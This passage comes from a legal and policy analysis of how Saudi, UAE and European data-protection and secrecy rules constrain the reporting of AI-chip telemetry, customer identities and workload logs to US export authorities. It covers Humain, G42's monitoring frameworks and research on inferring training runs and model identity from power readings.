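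The Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) covers the processing of personal data in the kingdom, and processing abroad if the data is about Saudi residents, according to the investment ministry's official English text (MISA, 2025). The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) enforces the law and also leads the national AI strategy, which aims to attract about $20 billion in data and AI investment. The privacy regulator therefore has its own interest in importing the chips.

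Article 29 of the law and the transfer regulation, SDAIA's *لائحة نقل البيانات الشخصية إلى خارج المملكة* (2024), set four tests for sending personal data abroad:

1. The transfer must have a permitted purpose. It can carry out an agreement to which Saudi Arabia is a party, serve the kingdom's interests or perform an obligation involving the person concerned. The regulation adds central processing that a company needs for its activities, a service or benefit to the person, and scientific research.
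2. The transfer must not harm national security or the kingdom's vital interests.
3. The destination must protect personal data at least as well as Saudi law does.
4. The company must send no more personal data than it needs to.

SDAIA is supposed to publish a list of countries that pass the third test, but it had not done so by November 2025, according to King & Spalding. One criterion for the list, that a country's disclosure requirements must not conflict with Saudi disclosure rules, may count against the United States. SDAIA would have to consider BIS's power to demand records from companies that deal in US chips.

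#### Exemptions and safeguards

A company can be exempt from the third and fourth tests, but never from the national security test. Three of the exemptions could apply to telemetry.

| Exemption | Safeguard | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers between public bodies, under an agreement or in the kingdom's interests | Standard data protection clauses in the agreement or memorandum | A Saudi authority passes reports to BIS |
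| One-off or short-term transfers about a limited number of people, with no sensitive data | Standard contractual clauses or a certified recipient | Humain tells a US supplier who owns one of its customers |
| Central operations of a multinational group | Binding rules for the group, standard clauses or a certified recipient | Amazon's Saudi business sends staff records to headquarters |

SDAIA issued rules for the certificates in February 2026, and companies outside Saudi Arabia can apply for them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority issued rules governing the issuance of accreditation*. But in July SDAIA was still consulting on standards for the bodies that would issue the certificates, so vendors will probably have to rely on contractual clauses for now.

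Saudi Arabia's data transfer regulation does not require a person's explicit consent for every transfer, and its safeguards are largely alternatives to one another. *Saudi Arabia’s Cross-Border Data Transfer Regulation* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, makes the rules sound stricter than they are by listing explicit consent among the requirements for a transfer.

#### The risk assessment

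A company that relies on an exemption must first write a risk assessment. It must also write one before sending sensitive data, such as health records, continuously or on a large scale.

Suppose Humain wants to give a supplier in California the names of three people who own one of its customers. In the assessment, Humain would state the legal basis for the transfer and its purpose, which is the due diligence that BIS's November rule requires. It would explain where the supplier will store the names, which safeguards apply and why the name of the parent company isn't enough. Humain would also have to estimate the possible harm to the three owners, including harm from disclosure to BIS, and describe how it would reduce that harm.

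Saudi law still applies if the supplier passes the names on, although SDAIA might struggle to enforce it in California. If the safeguards fail, Humain must stop the transfers and notify the recipients.

The PDPL allows fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million) for most violations. According to Akhbaar24's *سدايا تغرّم وتنذر جهات خالفت نظام حماية البيانات الشخصية*, SDAIA announced fines and warnings in June 2026. The main violations were marketing without consent, failing to report data leaks within 72 hours and failing to appoint a data protection officer, none of which concerns transfers abroad.

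The rules may change soon. In October SDAIA proposed amending the law's main implementing regulation to clarify its provisions on storing personal data, according to Al Watan's *سدايا تطرح تعديلات لائحة حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026). The consultation closed on November 5, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority closes consultation on proposed amendments* shows no final text. Operators should check whether the final version sets rules on where they must store the data.

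### Why regular reports to BIS are harder

Humain could argue that giving BIS its customers' names serves the kingdom's interests, because the national AI program depends on US chips. This argument is stronger than it would be in Europe, because Saudi law does not require a separate statute to recognize the interest. But Humain would still need an exemption unless a list of approved countries included the United States.

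The exemption for one-off or short-term transfers would not cover reports that continue for as long as Humain holds the chips. BIS would also have to sign Saudi contractual clauses or obtain a Saudi certificate, and a US enforcement agency seems unlikely to do either. That leaves the exemption for public bodies. Humain might qualify as one, but having a Saudi authority send the reports under an agreement with BIS would be safer.

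PwC's *Summary of the Data Transfer Regulations* explains that a transfer abroad is also a disclosure, which needs its own legal basis under Article 15 of the PDPL. Humain could cite its legitimate interests as that basis if the data is not sensitive. However, Article 16 forbids such a disclosure if it would conflict with the kingdom's interests or affect its relations with another state. BIS particularly wants to know about Chinese customers, and China is a major trading partner of Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government, rather than a compliance officer at Humain, would have to decide whether naming a Chinese company's owners to Washington would affect relations with Beijing.

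### Rules for non-personal records

Saudi Arabia's national data classification policy has four levels: top secret, secret, restricted and public. It applies to data that public bodies produce or receive, whether or not the data is personal. If the Ministry of Commerce classifies a dataset as secret, Humain cannot treat it as ordinary customer data just because it is on Humain's machines. Under a 2011 law, public employees who disclose classified information face up to 20 years in prison. The law may also cover the staff of state-owned companies.

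SDAIA is now revising the policy. On November 27, Al Eqtisadiah's *سدايا تدعو العموم والجهات المعنية إلى إبداء مرئياتهم حيال مشروع تعديل سياسة* reported a consultation on changes that would clarify how to classify and handle data, and who is responsible. The consultation would be a good opportunity for Humain to ask how the classification levels apply to readings from a ministry's chips.

#### The cybersecurity rule that no longer exists

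Until 2024, the National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) required government bodies, their companies and private operators of critical infrastructure to store their data inside the kingdom. The new version of its rules, *Essential Cybersecurity Controls* (2024), drops that requirement, which Bird & Bird's *KSA* calls one of the most significant changes. The NCA has made matching changes to its rules for cloud companies (*Cloud Cybersecurity Controls*, 2025). Readers of older summaries of Saudi law may therefore see a conflict that no longer exists.

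This does not mean that the government has given up on localization. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia's Essential Cybersecurity Controls 2024 (ECC-2)* (2025) describes a transfer of authority over it, presumably to SDAIA, whose National Data Management Office writes data policy. The security controls still apply to government companies. Bird & Bird complain that the text does not distinguish wholly state-owned companies from those in which the government has a small stake. That ambiguity matters less for Humain, because the sovereign wealth fund owns it.

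#### The cloud framework

The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) regulates cloud providers. Its original framework, from 2018, barred them from giving a customer's content or data to third parties, including foreign governments, unless Saudi law required it or, for some data, the customer consented. Public bodies' more sensitive content had to stay in the kingdom unless another Saudi law expressly allowed it to leave.

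The 2018 ban is the closest Saudi counterpart to Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, and it is stricter in some ways because it applies even without a conflict with another law. CST has since replaced the framework with its Cloud Computing Services Provisioning Regulations. Humain would need to check the current wording before sending BIS even a company's name, and would be wise to include consent to such reports in its customer contracts.

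### What Humain could send to BIS

The table assumes regular reports directly to BIS.

| Record class | Without an official decision | Needs an official decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip identity and location | Serial numbers, chip counts and the location of commercial sites | Details of sites or machines that the government has classified |
| 2. Machine health and utilization | Averages for a whole commercial site | Detailed readings from machines reserved for a ministry |
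| 3. Customer identity | Names of private companies that have consented | Government customers that are not already public, and named people |
| 4. Workload logs | Private customers' logs without personal data, if the customers agree | Government logs, and logs containing usernames |
| 5. Content | Private customers' files without personal data, if the customers agree | Government files, and files containing personal data |

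Humain probably doesn't need anyone's permission for most of class 1 and much of class 2. Company names take more preparation because of the cloud rules, but named people and government work are the main difficulty.

The official decision could come from different authorities, depending on the issue. A ministry would normally decide how to classify its own data, while SDAIA would oversee transfers of personal data. Questions about the effect on relations with China might have to go to more senior officials. The Saudi government could make this much simpler for Humain by issuing one decision that lists the data fields the company may send.

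Putting customers on physically separate clusters would also help. If the Ministry of Commerce had its own cluster, Humain could report the number of chips in it and leave out utilization and job data. A shared cluster is harder to report on because a job log might list the ministry's work next to a foreign company's, and someone would have to remove the ministry's entries without making the log useless to an inspector.

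Humain may also have to run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Temperature and power readings would raise few problems under Saudi law. Humain could probably use standard contractual clauses to cover the dashboard accounts of a few engineers, though a long-running service only loosely fits the exemption for short-term transfers.

### What the AI partnership says about monitoring

The Commerce Department linked Humain's approval to the AI partnership that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in November 2025. According to a White House summary, the partnership gives Saudi Arabia access to American AI systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. The summary does not mention telemetry, inspections or Saudi data law, and neither government appears to have published the full memorandum.

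As a result, it is unclear whether the partnership could support the PDPL's exemption for transfers between public bodies. The exemption requires standard data protection clauses in the relevant agreement or memorandum. If the memorandum contains neither those clauses nor a duty to report, Humain would have to argue instead that the transfer serves the kingdom's general interests.

In a memo, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the reporting requirement in Humain's approval a "vague mandate" and urges the Commerce Department to publish the details. The institute mainly wants certainty for investors, but publication would also let Saudi regulators say which data fields they accept. The terms could matter well beyond this sale, since Humain's 35,000 chips are only 7% of the roughly 500,000 that the institute estimates a one-gigawatt site needs.

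### The draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has also considered letting foreign law govern some of the data in its data centers. A data embassy is a data center in one country under the legal control of another. Estonia created the first in 2017 through an agreement with Luxembourg, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Luxembourg officials cannot enter the data center without Estonia's permission.

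CST published the draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The draft has three kinds of hub:

| Hub | Who uses it | How foreign law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data and services | Under an agreement between the two governments |
| Extended | An approved operator and its customers | The guest country's law governs the hub, under agreements with the Saudi government |
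| Virtual | Customers of a service provider in Saudi Arabia | The law of a designated foreign state governs the customers' content |

A virtual hub would probably suit Humain best, because Humain could host foreign customers without handing a whole building to a foreign state. Saudi authorities would help enforce foreign courts' orders about those customers' content.

The Saudi Council of Ministers could end a data embassy arrangement in order to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty. It could also end one if diplomatic relations with the guest country ended, according to Pinsent Masons. The law's protections would then continue for 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allowed it, so that customers could move their data. A customer that also wanted to move US chips to another country might need a BIS license, and the application alone would take about half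 of the 120 days at BIS's average pace.

The draft is not yet law. The consultation ended on May 14, 2025, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* states that the draft had not been enacted at the time of writing. No report of its adoption had appeared by early December 2026. It would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, according to Reed Smith, so it could not apply before February 2027. The draft also leaves the choice of regulator to the Council of Ministers, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*.

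### Would a data embassy ease the conflict?

US export rules apply to a chip wherever it is, so a data embassy would not release Humain from its license conditions. The embassy would mainly change which law applies to customers' content (class 5) and perhaps to their job logs (class 4). Chip counts and temperature readings come from the operator's machines, so they would probably remain under Saudi law in a virtual hub.

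Suppose a French drug company rents Humain's chips through a virtual hub under French law, and BIS asks Humain for the company's job logs. Even without the hub, the GDPR would probably apply to the usernames in the logs, alongside US and Saudi law, because it covers a European company's data when that data is processed abroad. The hub would give the French company a stronger basis for asking Saudi authorities to respect the GDPR. Humain would then find it harder to justify sending the logs, but the terms of its US license would not change.

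The rules for non-personal data are less certain. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act protects data held in the EU, and a Saudi statute probably could not make a server in Riyadh count as being in the EU. French trade secret law might still apply, in which case Humain would have another set of rules to check before answering BIS.

If the United States were the designated state, a hub would be more likely to ease the conflict. An American customer's content would be under US law, so Saudi disclosure rules would be less likely to obstruct a US court order. But Saudi Arabia would give up some control over data in its territory, and other foreign customers might not want the same arrangement.

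Private hubs could make inspections harder. If Saudi Arabia and the guest country gave a hub the same protection as Estonia's data embassy, a BIS inspector would need the guest country's permission to enter, and Saudi permission would not be enough. BIS could refuse to license chips for such a hub unless the guest country agreed in advance to inspections.

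## United Arab Emirates: separate data regimes and monitoring built for Washington

Whether an operator in the UAE may send a record to the United States depends on where its data center is, where its customer is and what the customer does. Most of the country, often called the mainland, has a federal privacy law that is not yet fully operational. Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), have their own privacy laws and regulators. Health, banking and government data have further rules.

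G42, the country's largest AI company, has offered to show US officials far more than any published US rule requires. It can do so partly because the Emirati state supports the offer, but foreign companies that rent G42's chips may have different interests.

### The federal law still lacks its regulations

The UAE's federal privacy law of 2021 took effect on January 2, 2022. It allows companies to send personal data to countries with adequate protection. To send data to other countries, a company needs another legal ground, such as a suitable contract, the person's explicit consent or the public interest.

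The government was due to issue the law's detailed regulations by March 2022, according to DataGuidance's *United Arab Emirates*. It still had not issued them in June 2026, and no regulator had clear authority over private companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). That month the government announced a new federal authority for AI and data. It absorbs the Emirates Data Office, the law's intended regulator, which never became fully operational. Morgan Lewis expects the new authority to finish the regulations but warns that it could put its work on AI and digital government first.

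Companies will have six months to comply once the regulations appear, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in UAE*. Until then, a mainland operator that gives BIS the name of a customer's owner runs little risk under the privacy law.

An operator that sends compliance reports to the US may run a risk under UAE criminal law. The Penal Code, which Baker McKenzie's *Key Data and Cybersecurity Laws* (2025) lists among the main data laws, makes it an offense to disclose a secret learned through one's work without legal authority or the consent of the person concerned. The offense is not limited to personal data, so it could cover a customer's job log. It also applies in the financial zones, which are exempt from federal civil and commercial law but not from criminal law. An operator can reduce the risk by getting the customer's written consent to specific reports.

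### Two financial zones with active regulators

The DIFC and ADGM regulators already issue decisions and impose sanctions. The zones contain mostly offices, so few large chip clusters are likely to be inside them. Their laws matter mainly because businesses in the zones may rent chips located elsewhere. Since July 2025 the DIFC's law has expressly covered outside companies that process personal data for businesses in the zone, according to KPMG's *Strengthening data privacy and protection in DIFC*.

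Suppose an investment fund in the DIFC rents 200 chips from a data center on the Abu Dhabi mainland, and a Dubai supermarket chain rents the next rack. DIFC law would cover the usernames in the fund's job logs, while the supermarket's logs would fall under the federal law, which lacks implementing regulations.

#### Requests from public authorities

Article 28 of the DIFC law sets out what a company must do before it gives personal data to a public authority. Until 2025, the company had to take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the request was valid and proportionate and that the authority would respect people's rights under DIFC law, according to Hadef & Partners' *An analysis of adopted amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law*.

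KPMG explains that the 2025 amendment removed the requirement about the authority's own protection of those rights. The company apparently must now judge whether the authority's country is suitable instead, since Dubai Media Office's *DIFC announces enactment of amendments to select DIFC legislation* describes a clearer standard for assessing foreign countries. Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* reports that the maximum fine for breaching Article 28 rose from $10,000 to $50,000. People can also now sue in the DIFC Court without waiting for the regulator to act.

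Article 28 is easier for BIS to satisfy than Article 48 of the GDPR because it does not depend on a treaty. A request for the owners of one suspected customer could well be proportionate, but a monthly list of every customer's owners would be harder to defend. The operator would still need to meet the DIFC's ordinary transfer rules.

The ADGM's 2021 regulations broadly follow the GDPR, so an operator handling an ADGM customer's usernames also needs a ground for the transfer.

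### Health, banking and government customers

The federal privacy law does not cover public bodies, or health and credit data that have their own legislation. A separate 2019 law generally forbids companies to store or process health information from services provided in the UAE abroad, or to transfer it there, although the health ministry has made exceptions. The central bank requires the banks it licenses to keep their main customer records in the country.

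| Customer | Main rule | Could a log with usernames go to BIS? |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland company | Federal privacy law and professional secrecy | Probably, with the customer's consent |
| DIFC company | DIFC law, including Article 28 | Possibly, for a specific request |
| ADGM company | ADGM regulations | Only with a transfer ground |
| Hospital | 2019 health law | Not if it contains patient information, unless an exception applies |
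| Bank licensed by the central bank | Outsourcing and confidentiality rules | Only after the bank has checked those rules |
| Government body | Classification rules and the contract | Only with official permission |

As in India and Saudi Arabia, ordinary machine readings raise few problems under any of these rules, though a hospital's crash files would need the same checks as an Indian bank's.

### How G42 came to accept American conditions

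US officials once worried that American technology would reach China through G42. According to a Wall Street Journal account cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess the company. Gannon examined its leaders, security and Chinese partners, and later told Emirati officials what changes Washington wanted.

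G42 then replaced Chinese equipment and accepted more security and compliance requirements. It had cut its business ties with Chinese companies by November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

The Emirati government was closely connected to these decisions through Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

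### Inside the Regulated Technology Environment

G42 keeps its export-controlled chips under what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security rules and systems for its data centers. The company says it developed the environment with guidance from the US and UAE governments. G42 (2025) describes it as approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines.

The environment combines several kinds of control:

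- **Access.** Physical barriers and login controls restrict who can reach the chips. The computing systems are physically separate from cameras and cooling equipment, so that an attacker can't use a weakness in a camera to reach a server.
- **Screening.** G42 vets customers, workers and visitors. It does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the data centers.
- **Logging.** G42 continuously monitors and records activity.
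- **Segregation.** G42 separates regulated systems from others to prevent unauthorized use.

G42 says the controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security and privacy controls. Alex Trafton, who led the program, has since become Core42's security chief. According to Trafton's AI Infra Summit conference biography, *Alex Trafton*, the environment underpinned both the 2025 US-UAE AI partnership and BIS's 2026 decision to upgrade the UAE's export status.

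#### Watching for large training runs

Semafor reports that G42 collects wide-ranging telemetry in its facilities and can spot unusual activity as it happens, including changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns.

Load can help distinguish training from everyday use. In a large training run, thousands of chips may work together for weeks, their load rising and falling in step as they exchange results. The load from people using a finished chatbot usually follows the time of day.

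Semafor does not report what size of model would trigger an alert. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of some models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which gives a sense of scale. A GB300 can perform about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training used 40% of that capacity, each chip would perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. All 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department authorized for G42 in 2025 would then need:

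10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (35,000 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days

G42 would therefore have weeks to notice such a run. But a customer could disguise the pattern by mixing in other jobs, and some scientific simulations also keep many chips busy for days. Nobody could tell from the load alone whether a model is for weapons research or weather forecasting, so someone would have to ask the customer or look at the job.

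G42 also has to link each reading to an account to identify the customer, and the linked reading is then similar to a workload log (class 4).

### The 2026 assurance framework

On February 23, 2026, G42 announced its "intent" to build an additional assurance framework. The framework would center on a "common operating picture", a military term for a shared, current view of a situation. It would continuously show where US chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. The framework would also include channels for dealing with regulators.

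The framework would verify the chips' location, but G42 has not said whether it would use timing checks or some other method.

G42 also plans to use cryptography to track the use of its clusters down to individual tokens, which are usually words or parts of words that an AI model reads or writes. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the tracking more broadly, saying that the system tracks every token and workload on the cluster.

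The data could range from harmless to highly sensitive. A count of tokens per customer would be a usage record, while the tokens themselves would be the customer's content (class 5). Replacing each token with a simple cryptographic fingerprint would not hide much, because a model may have only 100,000 or 200,000 possible tokens, and anyone could calculate all the fingerprints and match them to the tokens. Using a secret key, or taking one fingerprint of a whole job, would protect the content better. G42 has not published its method.

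#### A voluntary system with a deadline

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that the framework was a voluntary pilot. He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The embassy still describes the system as a pilot, and neither G42 nor the US government has published test results.

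If the framework is voluntary, US law does not compel G42 to send these records, but G42 has a strong reason to cooperate. Under BIS's July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the approval that lets G42 and Core42 receive AI chips without a license expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects the two companies to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define that phrase.

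The published rule does not make the approval conditional on the new framework, but BIS will consider a new applicant's compliance capabilities and track record. Morgan Lewis expects existing Emirati compliance systems to shape what US officials ask of other companies in the region. G42's voluntary system could therefore become an unwritten requirement for its competitors.

### Who sees what

Only part of the monitoring arrangement is public. The Middle East Institute's complaint about the unpublished conditions on Humain's chips applies equally to G42's.

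| Party | What it can see, or would see | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| G42 and Core42 | Chip locations, machine readings, customer identities and activity logs | Whether the monitoring also captures content |
| UAE government | No routine feed announced, but its national security adviser chairs G42 | Which records officials can obtain, and how |
| US government | Real-time information about chip location, control and authorized use | Which agency receives it, and whether it includes names and job logs |
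| Nvidia | Machine readings and attestation results, if G42 uses Fleet Intelligence | Whether Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds covers G42 |

The US entry is the hardest to interpret. "Total transparency" might mean a dashboard that shows only whether each cluster is compliant, with the underlying evidence kept in Abu Dhabi, or it might mean that officials in Washington can open individual job records. The embassy promises visibility to "US partners", which could include companies.

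The UAE presumably does not want to share everything with Washington. In September 2026, Core42 and the UAE Cyber Security Council agreed to develop an AI cloud for Secret and Top-Secret government work (*Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU*, The Datatech Times, 2026). If that cloud uses American chips, the two governments will have to decide how much of it Washington can see. UAE government agencies have their own approval to receive chips without a license, but it does not cover their contractors. If Core42 received the chips, it would have to rely on its own approval, which expires in April.

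### Microsoft's data centers

In December 2024, the US government approved exports of advanced chips to a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE, according to an Axios report relayed by Nover (2024). Microsoft is also on BIS's July 2026 list of approved entities, and its approval has no expiry date.

Microsoft and G42 also have an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which accompanied Microsoft's 2024 investment. Despite the name, it is part of a partnership between the two companies, developed in consultation with their governments. The UAE Embassy says the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, but does not specify which records either company must share.

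The US government needs fewer special arrangements to get information from Microsoft's own data centers. BIS can ask an American company for its export records directly. In criminal investigations, the CLOUD Act of 2018 can require American providers to hand over customer data even if they store it abroad. UAE law still applies to Microsoft's local operations, so moving work from G42 to Microsoft doesn't remove the possible conflict between US demands and UAE law. Microsoft has to manage that conflict instead of G42, and US courts can easily reach Microsoft because its headquarters are in the US.

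Customers of G42 and Microsoft also face different risks. G42's system may show American officials activity that they would otherwise need a formal request to see. Microsoft does not advertise a similar live view, but US authorities have clearer legal means of getting its records.

That difference could shrink if G42 becomes a US company. According to Semafor, G42 began building secure systems partly in response to the CLOUD Act, which the UAE and other countries saw as a threat to their control over data. Depending on what BIS means by a US company, G42 might now have to accept being subject to that law to keep getting chips.

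### Customers who did not make the bargain

The UAE case is good evidence that a government can accept extensive foreign monitoring when it badly wants chips and has influence over the operator. It is much weaker evidence of what Germany or India would accept. Emirati officials helped design G42's controls, and the federal privacy regulations that might have complicated them do not exist yet.

Customers from other countries may be bound by data rules at home. G42 says the planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi could serve the roughly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometers. Many of those people live in India, where the securities regulator's cloud rules would normally bar a stockbroker from using the campus for regulated data.

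If a French drug company used G42's computing services, the GDPR would cover the usernames of its researchers in France. G42, as the company's processor, would need the company's instructions before sending those names to Washington. The UAE's consent would not replace those instructions, and an agreement between the UAE and the United States would not satisfy Article 48, which requires an agreement with the EU or a member state.

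G42 could ask customers to accept monitoring in their contracts. That would probably work for chip counts, and perhaps for the drug company's own confidential usage patterns. But the company could not sign away its researchers' privacy rights or a promise of secrecy it had made to a research partner. G42 does not mention customer consent in its announcement of the framework, so a prospective customer would have to ask which data fields leave the site and who receives them.

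It is also not entirely clear who needs BIS's approval. For license-free shipments, the company receiving the chips and all "end users" must be on BIS's list. A customer renting a few chips by the hour is probably not an end user, because BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export. A foreign company that took over an entire cluster for years would have more reason to check whether it counts as one.

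### Digital Embassies and Greenshield

In January 2026, a month before the assurance framework, G42 (2026) launched a two-part product to address other governments' concerns about control. Digital Embassies are agreements between governments on whose law governs data and systems in a foreign data center, much like the private hubs in Saudi Arabia's draft law. Greenshield, Core42's technical system for carrying out those agreements, controls who can log in, how the data is handled, what auditors can check and how services continue in an emergency.

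G42 compares sovereignty under this model to a flag that travels with a workload. A government using the model would keep "full legal authority and control" over its data, wherever the chips are. Core42 already has computing clusters in North America, Europe and the UAE that could host such workloads.

This promise is hard to reconcile with a system that tracks every workload for American officials. Suppose Kenya put its tax records in a Digital Embassy in Abu Dhabi. Greenshield could enforce Kenya's rules on who may open the files. But if the common operating picture also covered that cluster, American officials might learn when Kenya's tax authority was running large jobs and how many chips it used. Kenya would not have full control over these usage records, even if nobody outside Kenya could read its tax returns.

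The two products could work together if G42 let the United States see only chip identity, location and a yes-or-no answer on whether the customer was authorized. G42 has not said whether it would do this. At the launch, it described discussions with partner countries as advancing but did not name any country that had signed a Digital Embassy agreement.

G42 designed the offer for governments, so private customers such as the French drug company would get less from it. They could benefit from Greenshield's access controls, but only their government can sign the agreement that the legal protection depends on. US export rules would still apply to the chips, as with the proposed Saudi hubs, so Kenya would also need Washington's consent to set a firm limit on what American officials could see.

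## What cloud customers need to keep secret

A customer may object to a report about its work even if data law lets the operator send it. Companies rent chips for projects that competitors and foreign governments would like to know about, and large customers usually make the operator promise confidentiality before renting.

For an AI developer, the most valuable secret is usually the model weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. The training data may be just as hard to replace if it includes laboratory results or licensed documents. A model's architecture (its internal design) and the size of a training run are less useful to a thief, but a competitor can learn from them what the developer is building and roughly what it is spending. EU and US law protect such information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret,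 so a developer that lets its cloud provider share job logs freely could weaken its legal claim.

Banks and hospitals hold other people's secrets. Section 203 of Germany's Criminal Code punishes doctors who reveal what patients tell them, and it also covers outside technicians who help doctors with their work. A neocloud's engineer who sent a vendor a crash file containing patient data could therefore be committing a crime. A defense ministry or intelligence service may want to hide even that it is a customer, since a sudden increase in its computing could suggest that it is preparing something.

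### What operators promise

CoreWeave, an American neocloud, has submitted contracts with two of its largest customers to the US securities regulator. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI restricts CoreWeave more than its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta does.

| Term | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to a government | To comply with the law or a binding official demand | To comply with a court order or subpoena, and to deal with fraud, security or technical problems |
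| Notice to the customer | In writing, before CoreWeave discloses OpenAI's data | Reasonable notice, where the law allows it |
| Usage statistics | Only for running the service, and only if they cannot reveal OpenAI's secrets | CoreWeave owns them and can use them internally if they do not identify Meta |
| The relationship itself | The contract's existence is confidential | The contract's terms are confidential, and CoreWeave may not comment on the relationship publicly |

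Both contracts exempt breaches of their confidentiality sections from the general limit on damages, so an operator that sent the wrong report could face a very large claim.

Neither contract distinguishes between domestic and foreign governments. If the neocloud in Frankfurt used the OpenAI wording, it could disclose customer data in response to a binding demand from a regulator with "oversight authority" over it. BIS might claim that authority over anyone holding US chips, while the customer might reply that a US agency does not oversee a German company. An informal question from BIS would not permit disclosure under either reading.

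The OpenAI contract gives CoreWeave less freedom to meet Nvidia's requests because they are commercial terms, not legal demands. It does let CoreWeave share confidential information with suppliers that need it for work under the contract and accept equally strict secrecy. That could cover an error code that Nvidia uses to diagnose a broken chip. It is much less likely to cover the customer lists that Nvidia reportedly asks neoclouds for, since OpenAI's name on such a list would reveal that the contract exists.

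In its *Data Processing Addendum* for cloud services, Nvidia promises to try to redirect government demands for customer data to the customer, and to notify the customer promptly of official inquiries into personal data unless the law forbids it. But Nvidia's customer is the neocloud, so the drug company renting the neocloud's chips would hear about a demand only if its own contract required the neocloud to pass on the notice. It is also unclear whether machine readings count as "Customer Data".

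Operators can avoid some of these disputes by asking customers for export information at the start. CoreWeave's terms for its ARENA service require customers to supply trade compliance documents on request. A customer that has agreed to this has little reason to complain when the operator asks who owns it, but it could still object to a job log.

### What machine readings give away

The OpenAI contract bars statistics that are "sufficient to enable the discovery of" OpenAI's data or confidential information. It defines confidential information to include what CoreWeave learns "through inspection or observation". A power reading contains no customer files, but it could still breach the contract if someone can work out confidential information from it.

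#### Whether a customer is training a model

During training, chips repeatedly process a batch of data, calculate how to improve the model and update its weights. Chips running a finished model skip the last two steps, so they use power and memory differently.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine standard measurements once a second, including power, temperature, utilization and memory use. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from laptop chips to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and was almost as accurate with five seconds of data. It mislabeled about 3% of non-training samples as training, an error that could lead an inspector to ask an innocent customer for its logs.

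The researchers call the method "privacy-preserving" because it never reads code, data or weights, but its result can still reveal a secret. For example, an AI company would not want its rivals to know that it had started a large training run the night before.

A sensor outside the computer can produce a similar result. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen. The models had 4 billion to 21 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and all ran on a single chip, so results from a large cluster could differ.

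#### Which model is running

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize eight public language models from four families. Its inputs were ordinary software readings of power and temperature from an Nvidia A40, taken seven times a second for two minutes. It identified the family correctly 89% of the time on average. Within one family, it identified the number of attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, with 100% accuracy.

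Half of the eight models belonged to one family, so always guessing that family would have been right about 50% of the time. The classifier did much better, but it was choosing among small models it had been trained to recognize. A developer's unpublished design would be harder to identify. The researchers measured only inference and did not recover any model's weights from the readings.

Stronger attacks exist on other hardware. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes one that used power readings from ordinary processors to recover details of a neural network, including weights. Copying a frontier model from a data center's temperature reports would be much harder.

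The interval between readings matters a great deal, and a customer that checks only the list of fields could overlook it. At Fleet Intelligence's default setting, two minutes of data would contain two readings, compared with 840 in the *Energon* experiment. Neither *Energon* nor Rahman and Tajdari's study tested data that sparse. But at its fastest setting, Fleet Intelligence would match the rate Rahman and Tajdari used.

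#### How large the project is

Network records can reveal more about a large training job than a single chip's temperature can. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used such records to find slow jobs on a training platform connected with Huawei's cloud business. The records listed which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but did not include the data itself.

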